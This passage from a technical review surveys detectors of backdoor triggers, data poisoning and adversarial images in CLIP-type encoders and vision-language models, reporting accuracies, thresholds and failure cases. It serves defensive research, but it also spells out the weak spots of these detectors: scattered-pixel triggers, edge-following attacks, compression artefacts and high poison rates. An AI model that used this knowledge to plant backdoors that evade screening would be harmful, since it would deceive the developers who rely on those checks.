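Stein and colleagues tested their detector on each of six triggers after training it on the other five. Every test set contained all the clean test images and a stamped copy of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The images came from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In a harder version, they also trained the detector on one collection and tested it on the other. The table shows the detector's accuracy.

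| Held-out trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 to GTSRB | GTSRB to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Watermark blended into the picture | 96.1% | 94.9% | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| Square whose pattern depends on the class | 96.4% | 95.7% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Faint change to the whole picture | 93.9% | 94.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| Faint change to a few pixels | 96.5% | 87.0% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| Checkerboard square in a corner | 75.5% | 85.0% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
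| Scattered pixels | 58.9% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Average | 86.2% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 75.3% |

The averages are good for a detector with so few trainable parameters. Three conventional networks trained on the same images without CLIP averaged between 57% and 64%, and did no better than guessing on the checkerboard square. CLIP's knowledge of the word "backdoored" doesn't explain the difference, because with the wording fixed at "a photo of", accuracy was between 50% and 54% on CIFAR-10 and between 52% and 74% on the traffic signs.

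These accuracies overstate how useful the detector would be for screening. On an even mixture of clean and poisoned images, recall minus the false positive rate equals twice the accuracy minus 100%. At 59% accuracy the difference is 18 points, so if the detector flagged 5% of clean images, it caught 23% of those with scattered pixels. At 96% accuracy, the false positive rate could still be as high as 8%. Stein and colleagues don't report recall and the false positive rate separately.

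The six triggers also come in pairs from three earlier attack papers, so the training data always included a trigger from the same paper as the held-out one. This may have helped with the watermark and the class-dependent square, which are one of the pairs. It helped little with the scattered pixels, which are paired with the checkerboard.

The detector recognised another trigger in the table 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, even though that trigger also changes only a small fraction of the pixels. The small number of changed pixels therefore does not by itself explain why scattered pixels are hard to detect. The difference may come from how the attacker chose the changes, since an optimisation procedure produced the other trigger, whereas the scattered pixels are random. In a later paper, Stein and colleagues suggest that random pixels resemble sensor noise or natural texture.

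Such triggers may be easier to find in CIFAR-10 than in web images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and CLIP takes images 224 pixels wide, so each trigger pixel is enlarged to a block seven pixels wide before the encoder processes it. A large web photograph is shrunk, which weakens the trigger.

Detectors scored 11 to 13 points lower on average when moved to a new image collection. The exception was scattered pixels, which they detected slightly better in the unfamiliar collection. Stein and colleagues attribute the improvement on CIFAR-10 to the greater variety of the traffic-sign data used in training. But variety can't be the full explanation, because a detector trained on CIFAR-10, which they consider less varied, also did better on traffic signs than one trained on traffic signs.

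### A more flexible detector and a library of known triggers

*Prompt-Conditioned Vision-Language Models for Detecting Unseen Backdoor Images*, by Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, describes a later version that adjusts the texts to each image. A small network computes a shift from the image's embedding, and the detector adds this shift to all three learned word vectors. The boundary is no longer flat, because t_b and t_c now depend on the image.

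In the same leave-one-out test, the new version's average accuracy rose to 88.8% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 79.2% on GTSRB. On GTSRB's traffic signs, accuracy dropped from 94% to 74% for the faint change to the whole picture and from 85% to 69% for the checkerboard square. Scattered pixels remained the hardest trigger, at 63% and 60%. Across the two collections, the new version averaged 84%, two points below the old one. The paper compares the new version only with networks trained from scratch.

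A nonlinear decision boundary may fit the five training triggers more closely and transfer less well to the sixth. That would explain the drop on GTSRB, but the new version also used a different CLIP encoder, so the cause is uncertain.

*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger–Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) tests a third detector, which identifies both the trigger and the object in an image. The paper held out combinations of trigger and object from training, instead of holding out triggers. For example, the detector might be trained on square patches on stop signs and pixel noise on speed-limit signs, then tested on a square patch on a yield sign. It identified the trigger correctly more than 98% of the time. When between 5% and 15% of the traffic-sign images were poisoned, it found over 97% of the poisoned images.

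These results are much better than the leave-one-out results, but the problem was easier because the detector had trained on every trigger in the test. Stein and colleagues state that the method needs a library of known triggers and that finding entirely new ones is future work. They also had not tried it on PGD or FGSM images. The method would suit a developer searching for published triggers on any kind of picture, but these results don't show whether it can detect a newly invented trigger.

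### Attacks from the same family

Tests on adversarial noise cover more attacks, though many of them are close relatives. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a detector on one attack at a time and tested it on seven others. It combines prompt tuning with an adapter, a small network that modifies CLIP's image embedding f:

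f* = αA(f) + (1 − α)f

Here A is the adapter and α sets how much of its output to mix in. All the images showed faces, so the test covers new attacks but not new image sources.

Seven of the eight attacks are FGSM or methods derived directly from it. They include PGD, DI-FGSM (which randomly resizes the image at each step) and TI-FGSM (which smooths the direction of each change so that the attack still works if the picture shifts slightly). The eighth, TIPIM, alters a face to hide the person's identity from face recognition. The table shows some of the results as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for clean and altered images.

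| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on TI-FGSM | Tested on TIPIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 99.2% | 94.4% | 84.4% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| DI-FGSM | 99.1% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| TI-FGSM | 94.2% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| TIPIM | 93.5% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD detected most other attacks in the family almost perfectly but did worst on TIPIM. The detector trained on TI-FGSM did much better on TIPIM and worse on PGD. Training on an attack similar to the one being detected therefore mattered more than training on a well-known attack.

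The failure was probably less severe than the score of 84.4% suggests. Accuracy on the same images was 94.5%, and the two figures can differ that much only if the test set was split very unevenly between clean and attacked images. All the reported scores fit a set in which about 7% of the images were clean and nearly all of the extra mistakes were missed attacks. In that case, the detector trained on FGSM missed about 6% of TIPIM images.

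Zhang and colleagues also compared two limits on the change to a colour value, 5/255 and 10/255. The table apparently uses the smaller limit. At the larger one, the score of the detector trained on FGSM rose to 98.8% on TIPIM but stayed at about 94% on TI-FGSM, both of which were absent from its training.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with FeatureLens, the detector that uses 51 hand-designed measurements instead of an encoder. They trained it on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DAmageNet, an existing collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures, and tested it on the other three. They also tried three classifiers: a support vector machine, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

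The lowest accuracy was 86.2%, for the neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. In Yang and colleagues' results, the support vector machine had a higher average accuracy than XGBoost, 96.9% compared with 95.2%, although they call XGBoost the best classifier overall. XGBoost had the higher AUC, 99.6% compared with 98.5%.

The two measures differ because a new attack can shift all the scores without changing their order. In the neural network's worst case, the AUC was still 99.2%. The detector ranked altered images above clean ones almost perfectly, and most of the errors came from a misplaced threshold. A defender can reset the threshold if suitable labelled images are available, but no threshold can fully separate clean and altered images whose scores overlap.

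### Attacks that leave different traces

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) covers attacks that differ more from one another. Its detector compares an image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. With a frozen CLIP-type model, this gives 70 cosine similarities, which the detector reduces to 43 measurements. These describe, among other things, which categories match best, whether related prompts get similar scores, and how far the scores are from those of clean images.

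The most useful addition was a check on stability. The detector shifts the image slightly, blurs it a little or changes its contrast, embeds each version, and computes

S(x) = (1/|A|) Σ cos(z(x), z(a(x)))

where z is the encoder and A the set of small transformations a. Adversarial noise often depends on the exact pixels, so a slight shift or blur can move the embedding of an altered image more than that of a clean one. Adding two stability measurements to the basic category statistics raised the share of PGD images caught at a 5% false positive rate from 74% to 88%. With all 43 measurements it was 93%.

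Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, using three image collections and three encoders. AUC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%. It was generally higher for AutoAttack, which includes versions of PGD, than for Carlini-Wagner or for Flow, which warps the picture instead of adding noise. On CIFAR-10, one detector's AUC for Carlini-Wagner was 99.6% after training on that attack and 90.4% after training on PGD.

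An AUC of 90% is not much use for screening. If scores for clean and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 57% of altered images at a 5% false positive rate, or 30% at 1%. The same calculation gives 93% for the PGD detector above, which matches the measured value.

This test is easier than screening a web crawl for two reasons. The attacks targeted the same encoder that the detector uses, so they were bound to disturb its output, whereas an attacker on the web might target a different network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran Carlini-Wagner with a confidence setting of 10, which forces a larger change than the minimum. With one of the encoders on Tiny-ImageNet, one of the three collections, a simple score based on CLIP's confidence in its own classification also had an AUC above 99% for every attack, so the response profile added nothing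 there.

Krakover and colleagues train their full detector, A4D, on 200 clean images, so they do not have to choose an attack to train on. It learns how the images' similarities to ten texts about noise and tampering vary from image to image. They tested it on seven attacks against four classifiers that the detector cannot access. The table shows its AUC on Tiny-ImageNet for four of those attacks.

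| Attacked classifier | PGD | Square | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7% | 93.6% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 98.2% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4% | 98.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% |

A4D detected Square almost as easily as it detected PGD, even though Square searches by trial and error and doesn't use the network's gradients. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool do use gradients, as PGD does, but were much harder to detect. The detector's success therefore depends more on what the change looks like than on the procedure that produced it.

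In measurements by Krakover and colleagues, the changes made by Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool tend to follow the edges of objects, while most other attacks spread something like random noise over the picture. CLIP is sensitive to added noise, but a change along an existing edge probably looks more like ordinary detail. This may also explain why Gupta and Passerone's detector, which uses a CLIP-type encoder, performs worse on Carlini-Wagner.

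A4D depends somewhat on particular attacks, because Krakover and colleagues used attacked images to choose both the texts and the method for combining the ten similarities.

A detector tuned on one attack can do worse than chance on another. As a baseline, Krakover and colleagues ran an older detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of clean images. In a version apparently tuned only on FGSM, its AUC on attacks against ResNet-34 was 92% for FGSM and 13% for PGD. An AUC below 50% means the detector tended to rate altered images as cleaner than clean ones.

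### Looking inside a vision-language model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports the most thorough test of new domains and new attacks together. Its detector, SAEgis, examines the internal activity of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text and answers in text. The model is the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and its weights stay frozen.

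SAEgis adds a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each part of the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Here the collection has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 can be active for any one part of the image. The autoencoder trains on 500,000 samples, and its only goal is to reproduce the model's activity from those few features. Building the detector then takes three steps:

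1. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model. For each feature i, compute a score for each image by multiplying its highest activation by log(1 + n_i), where n_i is the number of image parts in which the feature is active. The logarithm keeps features that are active everywhere from dominating.
2. Subtract the feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked images, and keep the 256 features with the largest differences.
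3. For each of another 100 clean images, count how many of the 256 features are active in an average part of the image. Set the threshold so that only 2% of these images exceed it.

SAEgis sets its threshold using only clean images, but it needs labelled attacked images to choose its features. It needs few of them, and with ten instead of 100, its F1 score in one test on a new domain was still about 80%.

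The tests used two collections of ordinary pictures, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and one collection of medical images. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, mislead vision-language models about what a picture shows. The study also tested two other detectors for comparison. The first, a much simpler "dense" detector, averages the model's raw activity over clean images and over attacked images, then checks which average is closer to a new image's activity. Of the methods tested, it is the nearest equivalent to a frozen encoder with a classical classifier. The second, PIP, gives the model an irrelevant question about the picture and feeds the model's attention patterns to a support vector machine.

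In the tests on new domains, the attack stayed the same and the images changed, for example from medical images to ordinary ones. The table gives averages over all attacks and pairs of image collections.

| Detector | F1, familiar domain | Precision, new domain | Recall, new domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense, one layer | 93.0% | 67.8% | 92.5% |
| Dense, three layers | 98.0% | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| PIP | 95.0% | 96.8% | 70.4% |
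| SAEgis, one layer | 93.7% | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3% | 93.1% | 96.2% |

The three-layer dense detector did slightly better than SAEgis on images from sources used in training. On images from new sources, it still caught nearly every attack but raised far too many false alarms. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 48% of clean images on average. When the one-layer version was trained on medical images and tested on LLaVA, it flagged every clean image in the tests for two of the attacks.

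The three-layer version of SAEgis flagged about 8% of clean images. That is much better, but still four times the intended 2%, and the worst case was 22%. The developers traced one such failure to clean images from the new domain, which activated more of the "attack" features than the images used to set the threshold. In another case, the new images activated fewer of these features, so the detector missed attacks. A threshold set on clean images therefore gives the intended false positive rate only if the new images resemble them, which is hard to guarantee for a web crawl.

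### Why the layer matters

The tests on new attacks kept the collection the same but selected the features with SSA-CWA, a 2023 attack, and tested on the newer M-Attack or FOA-Attack. Results depended strongly on which part of the model the detector examined. The table shows recall on M-Attack. Each test had 100 attacked images, so each percentage is also the number of images caught.

| Detector and layer | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
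|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense, projection layer | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| Dense, three layers | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAEgis, first vision layer | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 99% | 99% | 90% |

The projection layer passes information about the image to the part of the model that produces words. At this layer, the dense detector caught 87 of 100 M-Attack images and 85 of 100 FOA-Attack images on NIPS17 when it had trained on those attacks, but only 4 and 3 when it had not. SAEgis also did badly at this layer, but it worked far better at the first layer of the vision encoder, which mostly represents edges and textures. On the medical images, it scored 83% at the first layer, 56% at a layer between the two, and 30% at the projection layer.

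The likely reason is that different attacks change fine texture in similar ways but alter the model's overall interpretation of the picture in different ways. The top 256 features for SSA-CWA and M-Attack overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in deeper ones. The top features for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which use similar methods, overlapped almost completely throughout.

Detectors built on CLIP or ImageBind normally use only the final embedding, which is the most convenient output, but they might transfer better to new attacks if they also examined early layers. The sparse autoencoder isn't essential for this, because the dense detector recovered just as well when it used three layers. The autoencoder's clear advantage was on new domains.

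These conclusions rest on few images. The threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring of 100 clean images, so a different sample could change it considerably. Even a detector that flags none of 100 clean test images could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. The developers also chose the layers and the number of features using one of the tests they report, the transfer from NIPS17 to medical images with FOA-Attack, so the scores for that test are probably a little too high.

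### Compression and resizing

A detector that has learned to recognise file processing instead of attacks can also appear to transfer well. It will catch any new attack if the altered images went through the same processing as those in its training data.

This has happened with detectors of AI-generated images. In GenImage, a common dataset for training them, the natural photographs were JPEG-compressed and the generated images were not. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) reports that detectors trained on this data became much less accurate when the generated images were compressed too, even at the high quality setting of 95. Compression might have destroyed traces of the generator, so the study also tested the detectors on real photographs of faces. The more heavily these were compressed, the more often the detectors correctly classified them as natural. Real photographs contain no generator traces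 to destroy, so the detectors must have been treating compression as a sign of a natural image.

The same bias can distort tests of robustness. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to perform better on images compressed to quality 50. Correcting the difference in format changed the measured effect of compression, but not the ranking of generators by how hard their images were to detect.

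Detectors of poison and adversarial noise could also be recognising how a file was processed rather than the attack, since Ramos and colleagues could read an image's compression level from its CLIP embedding. None of the detector studies in this section reports a test that rules this out. But a detector that recognised only file processing would find all attacks about equally easily. Stein and colleagues' detector was close to guessing on scattered pixels, and A4D did poorly on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, so file processing can't account for much of what they detect.

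FeatureLens's support vector machine, trained on PGD, was 98% accurate on Carlini-Wagner, an attack on which Lorenz and colleagues' frequency-based detector had done no better than guessing. That result is open to doubt because FeatureLens did worse on another attack with changes that are normally far larger. When Yang and colleagues tested it on images designed to make a vision-language model ignore its safety rules, it was only 87% accurate with changes of up to 16/255, and reached 98% only when the changes had no limit. The clean and attacked images in the main tests may have differed in some way besides the attack, or Yang and colleagues may have run Carlini-Wagner with settings that produce large changes.

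Zhang and colleagues describe their clean face images as coming from CelebA and their attacked ones as made from CelebA-HQ, a reprocessed version of part of that collection. The wording may be loose, but if it is exact, the detector could have told attacked faces from clean ones by the reprocessing. That alone would not explain why TIPIM was harder to detect than the other attacks.

Compressing an image after an attack can hide the traces that a detector needs. *Detecting and Segmenting Adversarial Graphics Patterns from Images* (2021) reports that models trained without compressed images did far worse on compressed ones, even at JPEG quality 90, and recommends including JPEG compression in training.

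In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) explain why encoders retain these details. In web data, a picture's subject is related to how someone took and processed it. Football photographs in LAION's data tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the lens help a model predict the caption. To test this, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet so that the JPEG settings predicted the class to varying degrees, and trained a network on each version. The better the settings predicted the class, the more the network's embeddings revealed about compression. The embeddings also revealed more about resizing and the make of the camera, which the experiment had not manipulated.

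These processing traces may partly explain why thresholds fail on new domains, since medical scans and holiday snapshots differ in processing as well as subject. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the traces in already trained encoders, including CLIP, by adding a linear layer trained to make compression settings unpredictable from the embedding. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other kinds of processing. They also found that some encoders are good at recognising generated images partly because they are sensitive to such traces. Adding the layer might make a poison detector more stable across image sources, but it could also remove the signal the detector relies on.

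A developer can check an existing detector for this flaw without training anything, by resizing clean images, saving them again at several quality settings, and measuring the false positive rate at the usual threshold. If the rate rises sharply, the detector is responding to the processing. Processing attacked images the same way shows how much recall the detector keeps after an ordinary upload.

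## Can poison be found as outliers, without labelled examples?

To train a detector on labelled examples, someone must first make poison that resembles the attacker's. Outlier detection avoids this by comparing the suspect images with one another. It assumes that a model that has learned a backdoor gives poisoned images unusual embeddings. Unlike the one-class detectors described earlier, it also needs no trusted clean images. In tests on a few million image-caption pairs, discarding the outliers stopped most attacks. However, the defender has to train a model on the suspect data before looking for the poison.

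### Filters for labelled datasets

The oldest methods of this kind work on one class at a time. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a backdoored network can put two images in the same class for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its appearance, but it calls a stop sign a speed limit because of the sticker on it. Their method has four steps:

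1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Record the output of its last hidden layer for every training image, and group these outputs by class.
3. Compress each output to ten numbers and split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The fourth step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one cluster and then have it classify the images left out. The new network mostly assigned poisoned images to their original class.

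On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images with almost 100% accuracy when 10% of the data was poisoned, while clustering the raw pixels was only 59% accurate. But poison made up at least 10% of the affected class in all of these tests. A few hundred poisoned images among millions would barely move the two cluster centres in k-means.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of splitting the class. If R(x_i) is the network's representation of image i and R̄ is the average for its class, the score is

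τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

where v is the direction in which the class varies most. A large enough group of poisoned images stretches the class towards itself, so v points roughly at the poison. The defender guesses the largest number of poisoned images there could be, removes one and a half times as many from each class, and trains again. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one class, made a network misclassify about 90% of the images that carried the trigger. After filtering, the error rate on such images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

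Tran and colleagues also prove when the method must work. If ε is the poisoned share of the class, μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of clean and poisoned images, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The two averages have to be about 11σ apart at a poison rate of 5%, and about 245σ apart at 0.01%. The method can succeed with less separation, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but rare poison is clearly harder to detect this way because a handful of images can't determine the direction v.

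Both methods also need poisoned images to be separable from the rest of their class, and some attacks prevent this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the class to search given in advance. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images flagged was poisoned. According to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), even a single-pixel trigger can leave the representations of clean and poisoned images mixed together, although some of Tran and colleagues' successful tests used single-pixel triggers.

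*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each image's label with the labels of its k nearest neighbours in the network's representation, and removes the image if most of theirs are different. The method found nearly all the poisoned images from two clean-label attacks when k was well chosen. Like the other two methods, it requires class labels, which web images don't have.

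*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) introduced PatchSearch, which needs no labels. PatchSearch groups the images by their embeddings, cuts a likely trigger out of an image, pastes it onto others, and counts how many of them move into the first image's group. It then trains a classifier on the most suspicious patches, because the counts alone sometimes did not identify the poison precisely. The paper assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the picture. A colour filter or a faint pattern over the whole image would break that assumption. On a clean dataset, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5%, which reduced the trained model's accuracy only slightly.

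### Scoring each image within a random batch

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues present a method for image-caption data that makes no assumption about the shape of the trigger. A defender trains a CLIP model on the entire suspect dataset and embeds every image with it. The defender then draws a random batch of images, finds each image's nearest neighbours within the batch, and uses them to give the image an outlier score. Most of the paper's tests used batches of 2,048 images and 16 neighbours.

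Comparing images within small random batches saves computation, but it also helps to expose the poison. As Carlini and Terzis found, a backdoored CLIP model gives images with the same patch very similar embeddings. In the full dataset, a poisoned image would therefore have many close neighbours, all of them poisoned. In a random batch it probably has none. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the chance that the other 1,023 images in a batch of 1,024 are all clean is

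0.9999^1023 ≈ 0.90

The poisoned image is then alone in its region of the embedding space, far from even its nearest neighbours.

A harmless picture of a rare subject can also be alone in its batch. If one image in 10,000 shows a particular kind of beetle, a picture of that beetle has the same 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. The method relies on poisoned images lying further from all other images than beetle pictures do from pictures of other insects. That is plausible, because training strongly pushes a backdoored model to separate images that carry the trigger from those that don't.

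Huang and colleagues compare three scores. The simplest is the k-distance, d_k(x), which is the distance from image x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. It gives high scores to every image in a thinly populated region, including clean ones. SLOF, the simplified local outlier factor, corrects for this by comparing the image's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σ d_k(x) / d_k(o)

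The sum covers the k nearest neighbours o. A score near 1 means that x is about as isolated as the images around it.

DAO, or dimensionality-aware outlier detection, raises each ratio to a power:

DAO(x) = (1/k) Σ ( d_k(x) / d_k(o) )^m(o)

Here m(o) is the local dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data around o spread out in. In a plane, a circle twice as wide has four times the area, so doubling the distance to the k-th neighbour means that the images are a quarter as dense. In m dimensions, doubling the distance divides the density by 2^m. DAO therefore estimates how much denser the data are around x's neighbours than around x, and it equals SLOF if m is 1.

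The table works through three invented images with k = 3 and a local dimension of 2.

| Image | Its k-distance | Neighbours' k-distances | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 1.2 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.57 | 2.56 |
| Clean, common subject | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Clean, thinly populated region | 1.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

For the poisoned image, the three ratios are 2, 1.5 and 1.2, which average 1.57. Their squares average 2.56. The k-distance can't distinguish this image from the one in the bottom row, but SLOF and DAO can.

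### Results on ten attacks

Huang and colleagues poisoned CC3M in ten ways, each time choosing a poison rate just high enough for the attack to work. For the image encoder ResNet-50, the rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%. Most of the attacks were designed to make the model classify images as bananas. In the clean-label attack, the patch appeared only on images whose captions already mentioned the target. The table gives DAO's AUC for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a newer type of encoder. The last two columns show how often each attack succeeded against a ResNet-50 model before and after filtering.

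| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkerboard patch | 99.9% | 95.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch, clean-label | 97.1% | 70.8% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Colour filter ("Nashville") | 99.6% | 96.8% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.9% | 95.6% | 83.8% | 0.5% |
| Blended Hello Kitty picture | 99.9% | 84.5% | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Periodic pattern | 99.7% | 96.1% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
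| Optimised trigger (BLTO) | 99.9% | 94.3% | 98.3% | – |
| Three triggers, one target | 99.7% | 96.6% | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.8% | 86.8% | 74.7% | 15.0% |
| One photograph misclassified | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100% | 0% |

With ResNet-50, the ranking is nearly perfect. For all but two attacks, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned images flagged at most 1% of the clean ones. The exceptions were the clean-label patch and the attack using three triggers with several targets. At a poison rate of 0.01%, flagging 1% of clean images would still discard about 100 of them for each poisoned one, but a developer with millions of pairs can do without them.

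The results for ViT-B/16 are weaker, especially on clean-label poison, where all three scores had an AUC of about 70%. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time, but weak attacks are not always hard to detect. Warping succeeded 12% of the time against ViT-B/16, and k-distance still had an AUC of 98%. Huang and colleagues recommend using ResNet-50 to find the poison, even if the developer plans to train a different encoder on the cleaned data.

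They also tested four methods that don't rely on local distances, including isolation forest, Cognitive Distillation and ABL. Isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from all the others. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that gives the same output from the trained model as the whole image, since a trigger can determine the output on its own. ABL flags examples that the model learns unusually quickly.

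The fourth method is the detector in SafeCLIP, a robust training procedure from *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024). SafeCLIP initially trains on images and captions separately, so that a cat picture ends up near other cat pictures and its false caption about planes near other captions about planes. After one cautious pass over the image-caption pairs, it fits two bell curves to the similarities between images and their captions. It treats a pair as safe if the pair almost certainly belongs to the curve with higher similarities.

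The next table averages each method's AUC over the ten attacks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ABL | 54.1% | 44.5% |
| SafeCLIP's detector | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 93.4% | 62.2% |
| Isolation forest | 99.0% | 82.5% |
| k-distance | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| SLOF | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| DAO | 99.4% | 91.5% |

The more elaborate formulas were barely better than the plain k-distance. With ResNet-50, isolation forest was nearly as good as the local scores even though it ignores neighbourhoods, so the poison there must be isolated from the whole dataset and not only from its neighbours. The local scores had a clear advantage only with ViT-B/16.

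Cognitive Distillation was erratic. It did well on most attacks with ResNet-50, but its AUC on clean-label poison was 49%, no better than guessing. With ViT-B/16, its AUC on the ordinary patch was only 8%. It took 11.2 hours to score the dataset, compared with about 15 minutes for the local scores, not counting the time to train the CLIP model.

### Retraining on what remains

Huang and colleagues tested the filter as a defence against nine of the ten attacks. They deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new ResNet-50 models from scratch on the rest. The success rate fell from between 67% and 100% to below 1% for seven of the attacks. The colour-filter attack still worked 9.6% of the time, and the attack using three triggers with several targets worked 15% of the time.

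Huang and colleagues don't compare this with deleting 10% at random, but random deletion would leave about 90% of the poison in place. The fall in success is therefore good evidence that the filter found the poison.

Deleting so much data lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and some models improved slightly. However, the models were already weak, classifying only 16% to 17% of ImageNet images correctly, because 2.3 million pairs is very little data for CLIP. A one-point drop is therefore a larger relative loss than it would be for a good model. The loss was small partly because many outliers in CC3M are useless for training. Some are placeholders for images that are no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

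Deleting 1% of the data stopped the patch attack, and Huang and colleagues consider 5% enough for other triggers. But a developer has to choose the percentage without knowing the attack.

Filtering also combines well with a change to the training procedure. When Huang and colleagues added an objective that trains on images and texts separately, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time after filtering, including the two exceptions, and accuracy rose to between 17.4% and 17.9%. SafeCLIP keeps suspicious pairs but trains on their images and captions separately. On the unfiltered data, it stopped the ordinary patch, but the attack on a single photograph still succeeded every time, and three of the backdoors still worked more than half the time. Its developers reported reducing such attacks to 0% in their own tests, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup.

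### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images of CC3M by DAO score without adding any poison, and looked through the highest-scoring ones. Besides the placeholders, they noticed many similar pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset. That is more than the share Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor, so Huang and colleagues suspected that models trained on CC3M had learned one by accident.

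To check, they tried to recover a trigger from a trained model. They looked for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn any image x into

x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so that the mask determines how much of the pattern shows at each point. The search adjusts both to bring the embedding of x′ close to that of the cake caption, while keeping the mask small and the pattern smooth. When they added the recovered patterns to ImageNet photographs, their own CC3M model matched 92% of the altered pictures to the cake caption. A public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, trained on the larger dataset Conceptual 12M, did so for 99%.

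This kind of search might find a strong pattern for any caption, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the search twice on their CC3M model with a caption about a great white shark, and the resulting patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is uneven because the cake searches started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark searches started from random values. If the pattern adds a recognisable cake to a photograph and the model therefore matches the photograph to a cake caption, the match is correct.

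Nobody appears to have planted these pictures, but they show that a person can use an outlier score to find a suspicious group of images in real web data without knowing what to look for. A simpler check, listing the most repeated captions, would also have worked here, because one caption appears 798 times.

### When poison is common

Poisoned images stop being outliers once a batch contains enough of them to be one another's neighbours. Huang and colleagues measured this with the patch attack on ResNet-50. At poison rates up to 5%, the AUC of all three scores stayed above 99%. At 10%, it fell to 95% for k-distance, 65% for DAO and 63% for SLOF. DAO and SLOF fell furthest because they are ratios that compare an image's isolation with that of its neighbours, and a poisoned image's neighbours are now equally isolated poisoned images.

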